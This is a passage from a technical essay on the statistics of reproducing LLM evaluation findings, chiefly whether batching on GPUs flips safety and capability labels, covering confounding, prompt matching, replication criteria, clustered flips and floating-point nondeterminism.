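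Separating the factors requires a run in which one of them changes and the others stay the same. Adding more shared models is not enough. If each factor has the same effect on every model, another model repeats the same equation. If the effects vary between models, each new model adds one equation and four unknowns. More prompts would make S1 and S2 more precise, but would not show how much each factor contributes to the difference between them. Factors may also interact, which adds more unknowns. For example, a new scorer may matter only for a kind of refusal that appears on the new GPU.

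Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ran into this difficulty within a single paper. He asked language models to list the parts of a prompt, such as rules and conditions, then repeated the request to see whether the model returned the same list. He scored two lists by dividing the number of parts they shared by the number of distinct parts in either, so 1 means identical lists. Models averaged between 0.39 and 0.96 in one set of experiments, where most of the rules had explicit labels. The overall average was 0.22 in another set, which used unlabelled prompts from real projects.

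Consistency dropped when models had to find the rules themselves, but the source of the prompts, their content, the list of models and the share of completed runs also changed along with the labels, so Sarkar declines to attribute the drop to any one of these changes. Only four models took part in both sets of experiments. Their order stayed nearly the same, but four models were too few for him to tell whether that reflected a stable ranking or chance.

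Confounding can also produce false agreement. Suppose one team tests D and E on an old GPU with an old scorer, and another tests them on a new GPU with a new scorer. Each team makes 2,000 comparisons. The table gives invented numbers of flips for all four combinations of GPU and scorer, although the teams would see only the two they ran.

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old GPU | 20 (first team) | 8 (nobody ran this) |
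| New GPU | 32 (nobody ran this) | 20 (second team) |

The new GPU adds 12 flips and the new scorer removes 12, so both teams report a flip rate of 1.0%. A reader would reasonably conclude that neither the GPU nor the scorer matters, but a third team that changed only the GPU would find 32 flips and appear to contradict both.

Agreement on shared models is still evidence that the changes had little combined effect, since exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is weaker evidence about each change separately. When flips are rare, two flip rates can differ considerably and still be compatible, so two effects that only roughly cancel can look like replication.

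Totals can hide cancellation between models too. If D went from 12 flips to 2 and E from 8 to 18, both studies would count 20. Comparing each model with itself across the studies would reveal this, but it would miss cancellation within one model. For example, Llama 3.2 1B had 10 safety flips in the three-model study's audit and 11 in the seven-model study, but they went in opposite directions.

### Matching on prompts

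The same arithmetic can split the difference between two studies by prompt instead of by model. One compares results on the prompts both studies used and attributes the rest of the difference to prompt choice.

*Technical Report 138 v2* shows how large that effect can be. Its rerun used 187 prompts per model, in a selection that favoured unstable prompts. The safety flip rate was 1.68%, compared with 0.51% for the full set of prompts. A reader who matched the two runs on models and hardware alone might think that the models had become three times as fragile. The safety-to-capability ratio changed only from 3.7 to 4.0, so the choice of prompts affected the flip rate much more than the ratio.

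Sarkar found a case in which the choice of prompts accounts for the entire gap between two models. On his score for consistent lists, MiniMax M2.1 averaged 0.96 and its successor, M2.7, averaged 0.70. But M2.1 had completed enough runs on only 3 prompts and M2.7 on only 6. Both versions scored a perfect 1.000 on the 2 prompts they shared, so the whole 0.26 gap comes from prompts on which they can't be compared. The rounded averages imply that M2.1 scored about 0.88 on its one remaining prompt and M2.7 averaged about 0.55 on its other four.

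This does not show that the versions are equally consistent, because there were only two prompts and both may have been so easy that any reasonable model would get a perfect score. Sarkar concludes that the matched comparison provides no information, so it gives no reason to believe in the original gap either.

He had 18 common prompts for two other pairs of models. On these prompts, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored 0.39 and the smaller one 0.77, so the gap between them remained. For the two Mistral models, matching the prompts widened the gap from 0.03 to 0.06, still well within what chance could produce. Matching can remove a difference, leave it unchanged or enlarge it, and the only way to know which is to do it.

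Incomplete runs complicate the choice of common prompts. Sarkar planned 627 outputs for his experiment on unlabelled prompts and obtained 557. He notes that the missing outputs are not random, since a model that fails once on a prompt is more likely to fail again. If models tend to fail on long or confusing prompts, the prompts that two models both complete will be easier than the original set. Comparing the models on those prompts is fair to both, but the result describes their behaviour only on the easier prompts.

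Each additional matching criterion also removes data. The seven-model study made 33,355 comparisons in its main sweep. Keeping only the shared models leaves 14,295, and keeping only their AdvBench and jailbreak prompts, which test refusals, leaves 3,300 (recomputed). Matching on individual prompts would reduce this again. If two teams each draw 100 prompts at random from a benchmark of 500, they will share about 20 on average. With three models and five batch sizes, those 20 prompts would give 300 comparisons, with about two flips at a flip rate of 0.6%.

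Researchers can keep more data by matching on benchmarks instead of individual prompts. They would compare the models' flip rates on each benchmark, such as AdvBench, between the two studies. This is reasonable if both teams sampled the benchmark in the same way. It would fail for the rerun of the three-model study, which used the same six benchmarks as before but deliberately included only the unstable prompts.

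### Models outside the overlap

Models that appear in two studies are rarely typical, because a model is more likely to appear in both if it is well known, easy to download, and small enough for modest hardware. *Technical Report 138 v2* reports choosing models that could run repeatedly on a single consumer GPU. Banterhearts Research Lab had planned to include Gemma 2 2B in the seven-model follow-up but dropped it because the download required an approval that its cloud environment lacked. The lab dropped two of the five larger models it had planned to test for the same reason. As a result, the studies share three small models from two families.

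The overlap also shrinks over time when researchers access models through a company's servers. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's main ranking disappeared from the service he used within ten weeks, so a later study on that service can share at most the other four.

One can still ask when a result from the shared models would carry over to others. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory of this problem, which they call transportability. In one simple case, researchers can identify characteristics that account for every relevant difference between the units they studied and the units they care about. Among units with the same characteristics, the effect is then the same in both groups, and one can calculate

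effect in the new group = sum of (effect for each type × share of that type in the new group)

Suppose that only size affects flipping, and that small models flip on 1.2% of prompts and large models on 0.3%. If half of the shared models are large, their average is 0.75%. For a company whose models are 90% large, the predicted average is 0.1 × 1.2% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or 0.39%. This prediction requires that the shared models include both sizes, that the company's mix is known, and that nothing besides size both affects flipping and differs between the shared models and the company's. The last requirement is an assumption about models nobody has tested, so more data on the shared models cannot confirm it.

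No known characteristic meets these conditions for the batching case. Size does not, because models with close to 3 billion parameters had safety flip rates ranging from 0.34% for StableLM Zephyr 3B to 2.39% for Phi-2, even though the lab found that the rate fell within the Qwen 2.5 family from 0.98% at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.30% at 14.8 billion. Nor does the method used to train a model to follow instructions, which showed no association when the lab had at least three models per method (p = 0.942). The seven-model study had found an association (p = 0.008), but three of its four methods had only one model each.

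The best predictor is how often batching changes a model's wording. It is of limited use for extending the results to a new model, because measuring it requires running that model in batches, which is most of the experiment. Using it would mainly avoid the scoring. Agreement on two Llama models and one Qwen model is therefore evidence about those three, and the existing results don't justify extending it to others.

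Testing a claim about models in general calls for the full-set comparison, because the models that only one study tested are the ones that could refute it. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that batching affects safety more than capability in every model, and a comparison on shared models could never supply a new one. Kadadekar was right to test the first study's asymmetry on twelve further models and to abandon the general claim when those models did not show the asymmetry overall.

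A claim about the average model is harder to test because it depends on which models the average includes and how it weights them. The lab chose the last eight of the fifteen models to balance training methods, not to represent the models people use. Weighting matters even within the seven-model study. Five of its seven models flipped more often on safety prompts than on capability prompts, and the median of their individual ratios is 1.9, compared with 1.36 when all flips are pooled (recomputed). The pooled figure is lower because Phi 3.5 Mini had many capability flips.

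Kadadekar's paper says that when studies conflict, the published claim should follow the larger study or the one that tests the mechanism more directly. Size is a sensible criterion when the claim is about models in general and the larger study covers more of them. But the six other models in the seven-model study don't give it more weight for a claim about Llama 3.2 1B. Both studies made the same number of comparisons on that model, so they deserve equal weight unless one had a better scorer or more suitable prompts.

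## Judging agreement when few models overlap

On the three shared models, safety labels flipped 3.7 times as often as capability labels in the first batching study and 3.3 times as often in the second. The ratios look close, but the second ratio is based on 44 safety flips and only 14 capability flips. Four more capability flips would have lowered it to 2.5. Calling this a replication requires knowing how far apart two such ratios would typically fall by chance.

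A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true values. The method that produces it captures the true value in 95% of repetitions, provided that its assumptions hold. For a ratio of two rare rates, the calculation is simplest with logarithms, because the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) then depends almost entirely on the numbers of flips:

standard error of ln(ratio) ≈ √(1/safety flips + 1/capability flips)

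95% interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 × standard error)

With 44 and 14 flips, the standard error is 0.31 and the interval runs from 1.8 to 5.9. With the first study's 36 and 10 flips, the standard error is 0.36 and the interval runs from 1.9 to 7.5. These figures, and any below without a source, are recomputed from the published counts. They follow the usual starting point of treating flips as independent. That assumption is wrong, and dropping it changes several conclusions.

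### Six criteria applied to the same counts

The table compares the first study's ratio of 3.7 with two results from the seven-model study, one for the shared models and one for all seven.

| Criterion | Shared models (3.3) | All seven models (1.36) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in the same direction | Met (p = 0.0001) | Met (p = 0.04) |
| First estimate inside the second's 95% interval | Met (1.8 to 5.9) | Not met (1.02 to 1.83) |
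| Second estimate inside the prediction interval | Met (1.5 to 9.4) | Not met (1.7 to 8.0) |
| Direct test finds no difference | Met (p = 0.77) | Not met (p = 0.009) |
| Equivalent within a factor of two | Not met | Not met |
| Small telescopes | Met | Met |

Someone could cite the first or last row to report that the asymmetry replicated across all seven models, or any of the other four rows to report a failure.

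The most familiar criterion counts a repeat as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. This criterion ignores the size of the effect, so a ratio of 1.36 can count as a replication of 3.7. A repeat can also fail because it has too little data. At batch size 8 alone, the shared models had 8 safety flips in 1,404 comparisons and 2 capability flips in 1,455. The ratio of these rates is 4.1, larger than the first study's 3.7, but the p-value is 0.06, so a team that tested only this batch size would have reported a failed replication despite finding a larger effect.

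Checking whether the first estimate lies inside the second study's interval takes size into account but ignores the first study's error. If both batching studies had measured the same true ratio, the first estimate would have fallen inside the second's interval about 80% of the time, not 95%. With ten times as many flips in the second study, the figure would drop to 39%, because the interval would be narrower but the first estimate would be just as noisy. Under this criterion, a more precise repeat is therefore less likely to count as agreement.

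A prediction interval avoids this problem by combining both errors:

first ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors. Prasad Patil, Roger Peng and Jeffrey Leek proposed this criterion in 2016 for a well-known project in which psychologists repeated 100 published studies. Only 36% of the repeats were significant, but 77% of the new estimates fell inside the prediction interval. The weakness is that an imprecise original is hard to contradict. Here, anything from a ratio of 1.5 to one of 9.4 would have counted as agreement.

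A direct test using the same information divides the difference between the two log ratios by its standard error, which gives 0.14/0.47, or 0.29, and a p-value of 0.77. This doesn't show that the ratios are the same. The 95% interval for the second ratio divided by the first runs from 0.35 to 2.2, so the asymmetry may have shrunk by almost two-thirds or more than doubled.

To claim that two results are the same, researchers need an equivalence test, which presumes that the results differ until the data show otherwise. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then test whether the true difference lies within it. The statistician Donald Schuirmann worked out the standard version in 1987 for comparing formulations of a drug. Two results pass if the 90% interval for their difference lies wholly inside the margin. If the margin is a factor of two in either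 direction, the batching studies fail on the shared models, because the 90% interval for the second ratio divided by the first runs from 0.40 to 1.9. That interval also includes 1, so the counts show neither a difference nor equivalence.

Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" method (2015) is based on the smallest effect that the original study could reasonably have detected, which he defines as the effect it had a 33% chance of finding significant. A repeat counts against the original if its estimate is significantly below that level. For the first batching study, which had 46 flips, the level is a ratio of about 1.6. The repeat's ratio on the shared models is well above this, and its ratio over all seven models, 1.36, is below it but not significantly (p = 0.16). Simonsohn designed the method to identify original studies that were too small to support their claims, and it doesn't test whether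 the two estimates agree. He also recommends that the repeat have 2.5 times as many observations as the original, but the second batching study had no more observations on the shared models than the first.

Two analyses can agree on a conclusion but differ widely on the size of the effect, even without new data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyse published studies, in most cases using the original data. Effect sizes were expressed as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. In the 169 studies where the main model produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but its effect size was within 0.05 of the original in only 24% of the studies and within 0.20 in 50%. In the 82 of these studies that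 human analysts had also reanalysed, the model upheld 95% of the original conclusions and the analysts upheld 83%, yet the correlation between their effect sizes was only 0.11.

### A margin wider than the effect

Banterhearts Research Lab used an equivalence test with a margin of 3 percentage points, chosen to match its earlier reports. It compared each average score for batched prompts with the average when the model answered prompts alone. All 14 comparisons passed, but they could hardly have failed. The highest safety flip rate at any batch size in the main sweep was 28 in 3,276, so even if all 28 flips had gone in the same direction, the average would have moved by only 0.85 percentage points.

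With this margin, nearly any two flip rates in the batching studies count as equivalent. *Technical Report 138 v2* treats the 1.26-point gap between the safety and capability flip rates in its rerun as well inside the margin, although it presents the fourfold ratio between them as its main finding. Kadadekar notes that the average flip rates for four training methods differ by at most 0.28 points, also well inside the margin. But the margin also covers the difference between the model that never flipped on a safety prompt and the one that flipped on 2.39% of them.

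A margin of 3 points makes sense for an operator who cares only about the average safety score. For a claim about flip rates, the margin should be a fraction of the flip rate. An absolute margin of 0.2 points, for example, would let a rate of 0.6% change by a third.

### What one repeat can settle

Even a well-chosen criterion may have too little data to work with. Larry Hedges and Jacob Schauer made this argument in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication* (2019). A difference between two noisy estimates is noisier than either of them, so a test of whether two studies agree has less power than each study had to find the effect in the first place. (Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size.)

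Suppose two equally precise studies each have 80% power to detect an effect, which means the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the effect is absent in the second study, the expected difference between the two estimates is still 2.8 of those standard errors, but the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. A direct test of the difference will therefore detect the change only 51% of the time. To raise that figure to 80%, each study would need about 98% power on its own.

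Given the standard errors in the batching studies, a direct test on the shared models has 80% power only if the true ratios differ by a factor of at least about 3.7. That is the gap between the first study's asymmetry and no asymmetry. The agreement in the table therefore rules out little except that the asymmetry disappeared completely or grew enormously in the second study.

A replication is still useful without 98% power, which hardly any study has, because it adds data on the same question. If the two true ratios are the same, combining the estimates gives a better one. Hedges and Schauer argue against using the comparison of two studies to judge whether the first was right.

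### Flips that come in groups

The intervals so far are calculated as if flips were independent, but one unstable prompt can flip at all five batch sizes, because each is compared with the same solo answer. When a label has only two values, all of a prompt's flips on one model must also go in the same direction, because they start from the same label.

A single prompt can change the result considerably. Correcting the first study's apostrophe error, which affected one prompt, changed the audit's count from 31 unsafe and 18 safe flips to 26 and 18. *Technical Report 138 v2* tests both counts against an even split and gives a p-value of 0.09 for the original and 0.29 for the corrected one. Even the original count did not firmly establish the first study's "unsafe" direction.

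The report also gives p = 0.002 for Llama 3.2 1B, whose ten flips in the uncorrected audit were all unsafe. That calculation treats the flips as ten independent coin tosses. If they came from two prompts that each flipped at all five batch sizes, there were only two independent tosses, which would match half the time by chance (p = 0.5).

In the seven-model study, the shared models' 44 safety flips may come from as few as 12 prompt-model pairs and, by the same calculation, their 14 capability flips from as few as 5. Such repetition increases variance by a factor called the design effect. For safety flips this factor is up to 4.3, and at that maximum the 44 flips would carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

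This weakens the evidence that the flips reversed direction between the two studies. The first study's main sweep had 22 unsafe flips and 14 safe ones, while the second's had 7 unsafe and 36 safe. Treating the flips as independent gives p = 0.00004, but if the design effect was 4.3 in both studies, p rises to about 0.05. The reversal may well be real, but we can't establish that from the published counts.

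Anyone with the stored answers could calculate a proper interval by resampling prompts, a version of the method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 468 safety prompts at random from the 468 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep all 15 of its outcomes together (three models at five batch sizes).
3. Do the same with the 485 capability prompts, then calculate the ratio of flip rates.
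4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

The published tables don't give outcomes for individual prompts, but they do limit the possible answers. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for the ratio of 3.3 under different assumptions about the flips.

| What the calculation treats as independent | Interval | What the interval describes |
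|---|---|---|
| Every comparison | 1.8 to 5.9 | The same three models, if no prompt were used twice |
| Each pair of prompt and model, with the most repetition across batch sizes | 1.1 to 9.7 | The same three models on new prompts |
| Each prompt, with the same prompts also unstable in all three models | 0.6 to 17 | The same three models on new prompts |
| Each model | 1.2 to 11.9 | New models resembling these three, on the same prompts |

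The second and third rows are worst cases, and their formula is crude with so few unstable prompts. The truth for new prompts probably lies between the first row and the third. If it is near the third, the counts don't even show that the shared models' safety labels flip more often than their capability labels.

The evidence that the studies disagree over all seven models is also weaker than it first appeared. If we assume the most repetition across batch sizes in both studies, directly testing the difference between 3.7 and 1.36 gives p = 0.16 instead of 0.009.

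### Three models remain three

For the last row of the table, the bootstrap draws three models with replacement from the three shared models and pools their flips. There are only 27 possible draws. One consists of Llama 3.2 3B three times and gives that model's own ratio, 1.2, while another consists of Qwen 2.5 1.5B three times and gives 11.9. Each has a probability of 1 in 27, or 3.7%. A 95% interval can leave out only 2.5% at each end, so it has to include both, and it therefore runs from the lowest to the highest ratio among the three models.

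Such a range is less likely to contain the typical ratio than its label implies. If the three models were a random sample from some population, the population's median ratio would lie outside their range whenever all three ratios fell on the same side of it. That would happen a quarter of the time, so the range has a 75% chance of containing the median. At least six models are needed to raise that chance above 95%. Student's t method, which explicitly allows for the small number of models, gives an interval from 0.2 to 68 for the typical model when applied to the three log ratios. Both calculations assume a random sample, which the three models were not.

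Treating prompts as if they were models is called pseudoreplication. Banterhearts Research Lab blames it for the association between training method and flip rate that later disappeared. The original p-value of 0.008 came from treating 16,380 evaluations of seven models as independent. On the larger set of 15 models, the lab got a p-value of 0.131 with the 35,100 evaluations as the unit of analysis and 0.942 with models as the unit.

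The right unit to resample depends on the claim. To test whether these three models flip more often on safety prompts, one should resample prompts. To test whether small chat models in general do, one should resample models, and ideally prompts within each model too. Neither kind of resampling can show whether the result would hold with a different GPU or scorer, since each study used only one of each.

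The choice between counting comparisons and counting prompts matters even for a model with no observed flips. TinyLlama had no safety flips in 2,340 comparisons. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on a rate at 3 divided by the number of independent trials, which gives 0.13% if every comparison is independent. But the comparisons came from 468 prompts, and counting each prompt as one trial raises the limit to 0.64%. That is about the average flip rate of the shared models, so TinyLlama may be exceptionally stable or quite ordinary.

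### Rankings and correlations

Some findings concern the order of the models, for example which is the most fragile. Three models without ties can appear in six orders, so a second study has a 1/6 probability of matching the first by chance, and even perfect agreement can't reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The table shows how quickly this improves with more shared models. The last column counts pairs of models that the two studies place in opposite orders.

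| Shared models | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect match | Most reversed pairs with a one-sided p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | Not possible |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 0 of 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 1 of 10 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.002% | 6 of 28 |

Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the most safety flips of the three shared models in both batching studies, but two unrelated rankings of three models would agree on the top one a third of the time. The two Llama models swapped order, with 10 and 17 flips in the first study's uncorrected audit and 11 and 10 in the second study. The second study's one-flip gap is effectively a tie, so the swap is almost no evidence about whether their true order changed. Reports that give only ranks hide this, because gaps of one flip and a hundred flips produce the same ranking.

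The standard formula for the uncertainty of a correlation divides by √(n − 3), where n is the number of models, so it gives no interval for three models. The interval is still wide with 15. Kadadekar's correlation of 0.909 between changes in wording and safety flips has a bootstrap interval from 0.65 to 0.97, and leaving out one model can shift the correlation to between 0.79 and 0.93.

Noise also pulls correlations between studies towards zero. Suppose each model's true flip rate is the same in both studies. Chance will still raise some models and lower others, differently each time, so the measured rates won't line up perfectly. The psychologist Charles Spearman described the effect in 1904:

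observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability is the share of the variance between models that reflects real differences instead of noise. In the seven-model study, the models had between 9 and 26 safety flips each, with a variance of 50. If flips were independent, chance would produce a variance of about 15, equal to the average count. The reliability is then (50 − 15)/50, or 0.70. Two studies with this reliability would show a correlation of only about 0.70 even if no model's true flip rate had changed.

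Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability₁ × reliability₂). If both studies have a reliability of 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.56 becomes 0.80. To estimate a study's reliability, they can split its prompts at random into two halves and correlate the models' flip rates between the halves. If that correlation is r, the estimated reliability for the full set of prompts is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.54 gives 0.70. A jailbreak study in the next section also corrects its correlations for reliability.

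The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate. In the batching case, allowing for the most repetition across batch sizes raises the expected noise variance from 15 to 63, which exceeds the observed variance of 50. The estimated reliability then drops to zero, and the correction would divide by zero. With low but positive reliabilities, corrected correlations can exceed 1. The estimate also depends on what is repeated. Running the same prompts twice with greedy decoding would give almost identical flip rates and a reliability near 1, but this would miss the noise from choosing those prompts.

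Using the same prompts in both studies creates a further problem, because Spearman's formula assumes that the two studies' errors are unrelated. If a model happens to do badly on the shared prompts, it will do badly in both studies, and the observed correlation will be too high even before correction.

### Why striking results shrink

Researchers tend to repeat findings that stood out, and chance is more likely to have exaggerated those findings than others. If seven equally fragile models are each expected to produce 12 independent flips, the highest count among them will average about 17 by chance. A second team that retests the model with the highest count because it looked the most fragile should expect 12 flips, a drop of almost a third with no change in the model.

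A significance threshold has the same effect. Suppose the true safety-to-capability ratio is 2, and many teams measure it with the first batching study's standard error. An estimate must exceed 2.0 to be significant, so about half the teams will get a significant result, and their ratios will average about 2.7. If only those teams publish, later studies will seem to show the effect fading. The first batching study attracted a follow-up because its asymmetry was striking, so we should expect some decline from 3.7 even if nothing about the models or the conditions changed.

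Kadadekar's later test of the batching flips shows selection at the level of individual answers. He took 55 combinations of prompt, model and batch condition that had flipped in the first study and reran them on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Only 22 flipped this time. Because he had chosen combinations that had all flipped, their flip rate started at 100% and could only stay the same or fall, so the result doesn't show that the models had become 60% more stable. He did not rerun the combinations that had been stable, so it is unknown how many of those would have flipped and offset the drop. The GPU had also changed, so the drop mixes the effect of selection with that of the hardware.

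Of the 22 repeated flips, 15 went in the original direction and 7 in the opposite one, which is compatible with an even split (p = 0.13). When a label has two values, an opposite flip means that the model's solo answers on the H100 and the laptop had different labels. Different rounding in the two studies could have caused that difference.

### How many prompts a rare flip needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether one shared model's flip rate doubled from 0.6% to 1.2% between two studies. Each study uses a single batch size and its own random selection of prompts, so the flips within it are independent. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of prompts needed in each study is

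n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.006 and p₂ = 0.012, this is 7.84 × 0.01782 / 0.000036, or about 3,900. The seven-model study had 468 safety prompts per model, which gives 16% power. Banterhearts Research Lab estimates that detecting such a doubling takes about 5,000 prompts, but advises future studies to use at least 2,000. A study with 2,000 prompts would have 52% power, so it would miss a doubled flip rate almost half the time.

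Running each prompt at five batch sizes doesn't cut the number of prompts needed to a fifth. If the same prompts flip at every batch size, the extra runs add no information, and the team still needs 3,900 different prompts, while AdvBench contains only 520.

Showing that two ratios are equivalent takes more data. Suppose the true safety-to-capability ratio is 3.3 in both studies and the equivalence margin is a factor of two. For 80% power, each study needs about 148 independent safety flips and 47 independent capability flips. At the shared models' flip rates, with one batch size, this requires roughly 8,000 safety prompts and 8,000 capability prompts for each of the three models.

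## Experiments that change the hardware, the software or the seed

The two batching studies used different GPUs and different seeds, and reanalysing their counts can't show how much either difference mattered. Experiments that keep the prompts fixed while changing the hardware, the software or a seed indicate how large these effects can be.

### How a rounding error becomes a flip

The number formats that computers use round in the same way as the earlier three-digit example. BF16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, can represent 1 and 1.0078125 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 therefore gives 1.0078125 if the two small numbers are added first, but 1 if they are added to 1 one at a time, as Yuan, Li and colleagues show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same sum.

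A model computes most of its internal numbers by adding up thousands of products, and the GPU divides this work among its cores. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums for its own part of the output. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum between several cores and then add their partial results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains that splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, so the answer to one request can depend on how many others the server processes with it.

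At the last step, the model gives every token a score called a logit. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at a point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The first run's lead of almost 6 points corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the logits (recomputed). That is a single step in BF16 for numbers between 16 and 32, so one rounding step could erase the lead. The batching studies used FP16, a 16-bit format with steps an eighth of that size, so one FP16 step would erase a lead of only about 0.7 points.

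Once two runs produce different tokens, each continues from its own text, so the two replies can become very different without any further rounding differences. Suppose a model gives "I" and "Here" almost the same probability as the first word of its reply to a borderline request. "I" will probably lead to "I can't help with that" and "Here" to instructions, so a rounding difference can determine whether the scorer records a refusal.

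Most changed tokens matter less. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", but a scorer should treat these answers alike.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order of additions to the scheduling of the GPU's parallel threads, which could differ even between identical runs. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it doesn't apply to running a language model, because the usual kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU) fix the order for a given batch size. The lab repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gets exactly the same numbers each time. It attributes the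 variation to changes in batch size, which on a shared server depends on other users' traffic.

If the lab is right, a team that controls its batches can repeat its own results exactly on the same hardware and software. The control experiment described earlier supports this, since a small Qwen model's top-ranked token never changed when the model processed the same text twice, alone each time.

With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 descriptions of Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower, though. In a separate test, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for work that standard vLLM finished in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for another serving program. In one test with 50 trials, the normal mode produced 10, 13 or 18 distinct outputs, depending on which of three software components handled the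 model's attention calculations. The deterministic mode produced one output with each component.

### The same prompts on different hardware

To measure the effect on accuracy, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, always with greedy decoding. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems.

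| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The DeepSeek models vary most because they reason at length before answering, which gives them more opportunities to diverge. AIME'24 also has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The largest figure, 9.15 points, is close to the 9.1 points (recomputed) expected if each answer had a 50% chance of being correct.

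On the 500 problems in MATH500, over 90% of the same model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. If answers are as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, that spread implies that about 11% of them change in one of these ways between any two combinations (recomputed). Most of the diverging answers must therefore have reached the same result.

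Averaging many random samples makes results more stable than greedy decoding does. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per AIME'24 problem, the first DeepSeek model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. With 64 answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points. The researchers attribute most of this variation to limited precision, but much of it is probably ordinary sampling noise, because the standard deviation with 64 answers was 0.7 points even in FP32.

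Yuan and colleagues also compared how much the top token's probability varied under different hardware settings. The variation was larger with four GPUs than with two, larger in small batches than in large ones, and slightly larger on an A100 than on an L40S. These comparisons don't show which setting changed accuracy most. A new driver or library version may also change the arithmetic, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, so it matters that the first batching study did not record its version of vLLM.

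### Removing the effect of batching on refusals

Kadadekar also used the H100 rerun of 55 unstable cases, described in the previous section, to test whether the kernels caused the flips. He ran each case with standard vLLM and again with batch-invariant kernels, changing nothing else. With the standard kernels, 25 texts changed and 22 labels flipped, while with the batch-invariant kernels no text changed, so no label could flip.

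Batch invariance by definition requires a result of zero, provided that the kernels work as intended and batching affects the model in no other way. The rerun therefore mainly tests for other causes, such as a server that cuts prompts short when it is busy. It found no sign of one in these 55 cases, but other serving programs and larger models would need their own tests.

Kadadekar reran only cases that had flipped before, so the 40% flip rate in his rerun (22 of 55) does not show how often batching flips labels on an H100 overall. If only 0.2% of the roughly 14,250 stable comparisons in the first study's main sweep flipped on the H100, they would add 28 flips, more than the 22 he observed (recomputed).

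All 22 flips that recurred were on safety prompts. By the first study's counts, 44 of the 55 cases were safety prompts and 11 were capability prompts, so half of the safety flips recurred and none of the capability flips did (recomputed). The safety flips may be more reproducible, but the 11 capability flips may come from as few as two prompts.

### A second GPU

Batch-invariant kernels make an answer independent of the batch, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the kernels' results still depend on the GPU's architecture. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, found that even two GPUs of the same architecture can give different text. They were studying harnesses (the prompts, token limits and parsing rules around a model) with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that its developers had tuned on data about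 ageing. They ran it on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000 with the same requests and software, using greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels on both.

The two GPUs produced different token sequences for about 58% of requests, but no configuration's accuracy changed by more than 1 percentage point on any of the three sets of questions. Of the 54 confidence intervals for these changes, 2 excluded zero, and about 3 would be expected to do so by chance alone. All 9 main verdicts that Xu and Chen checked on the second GPU stayed the same.

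A change of GPU was unlikely to reverse those verdicts. One type, for example, concerned whether turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, so a shift of up to 1 point could reverse the verdict only if the drop was close to 5 points. Nine matches out of 9 would be compatible with up to 28% of such verdicts changing between GPUs (recomputed) even if the verdicts were independent, and they are not, because several rely on the same answers. Xu and Chen did not rerun 10 other main results for this model, including those of their injected-defect experiment.

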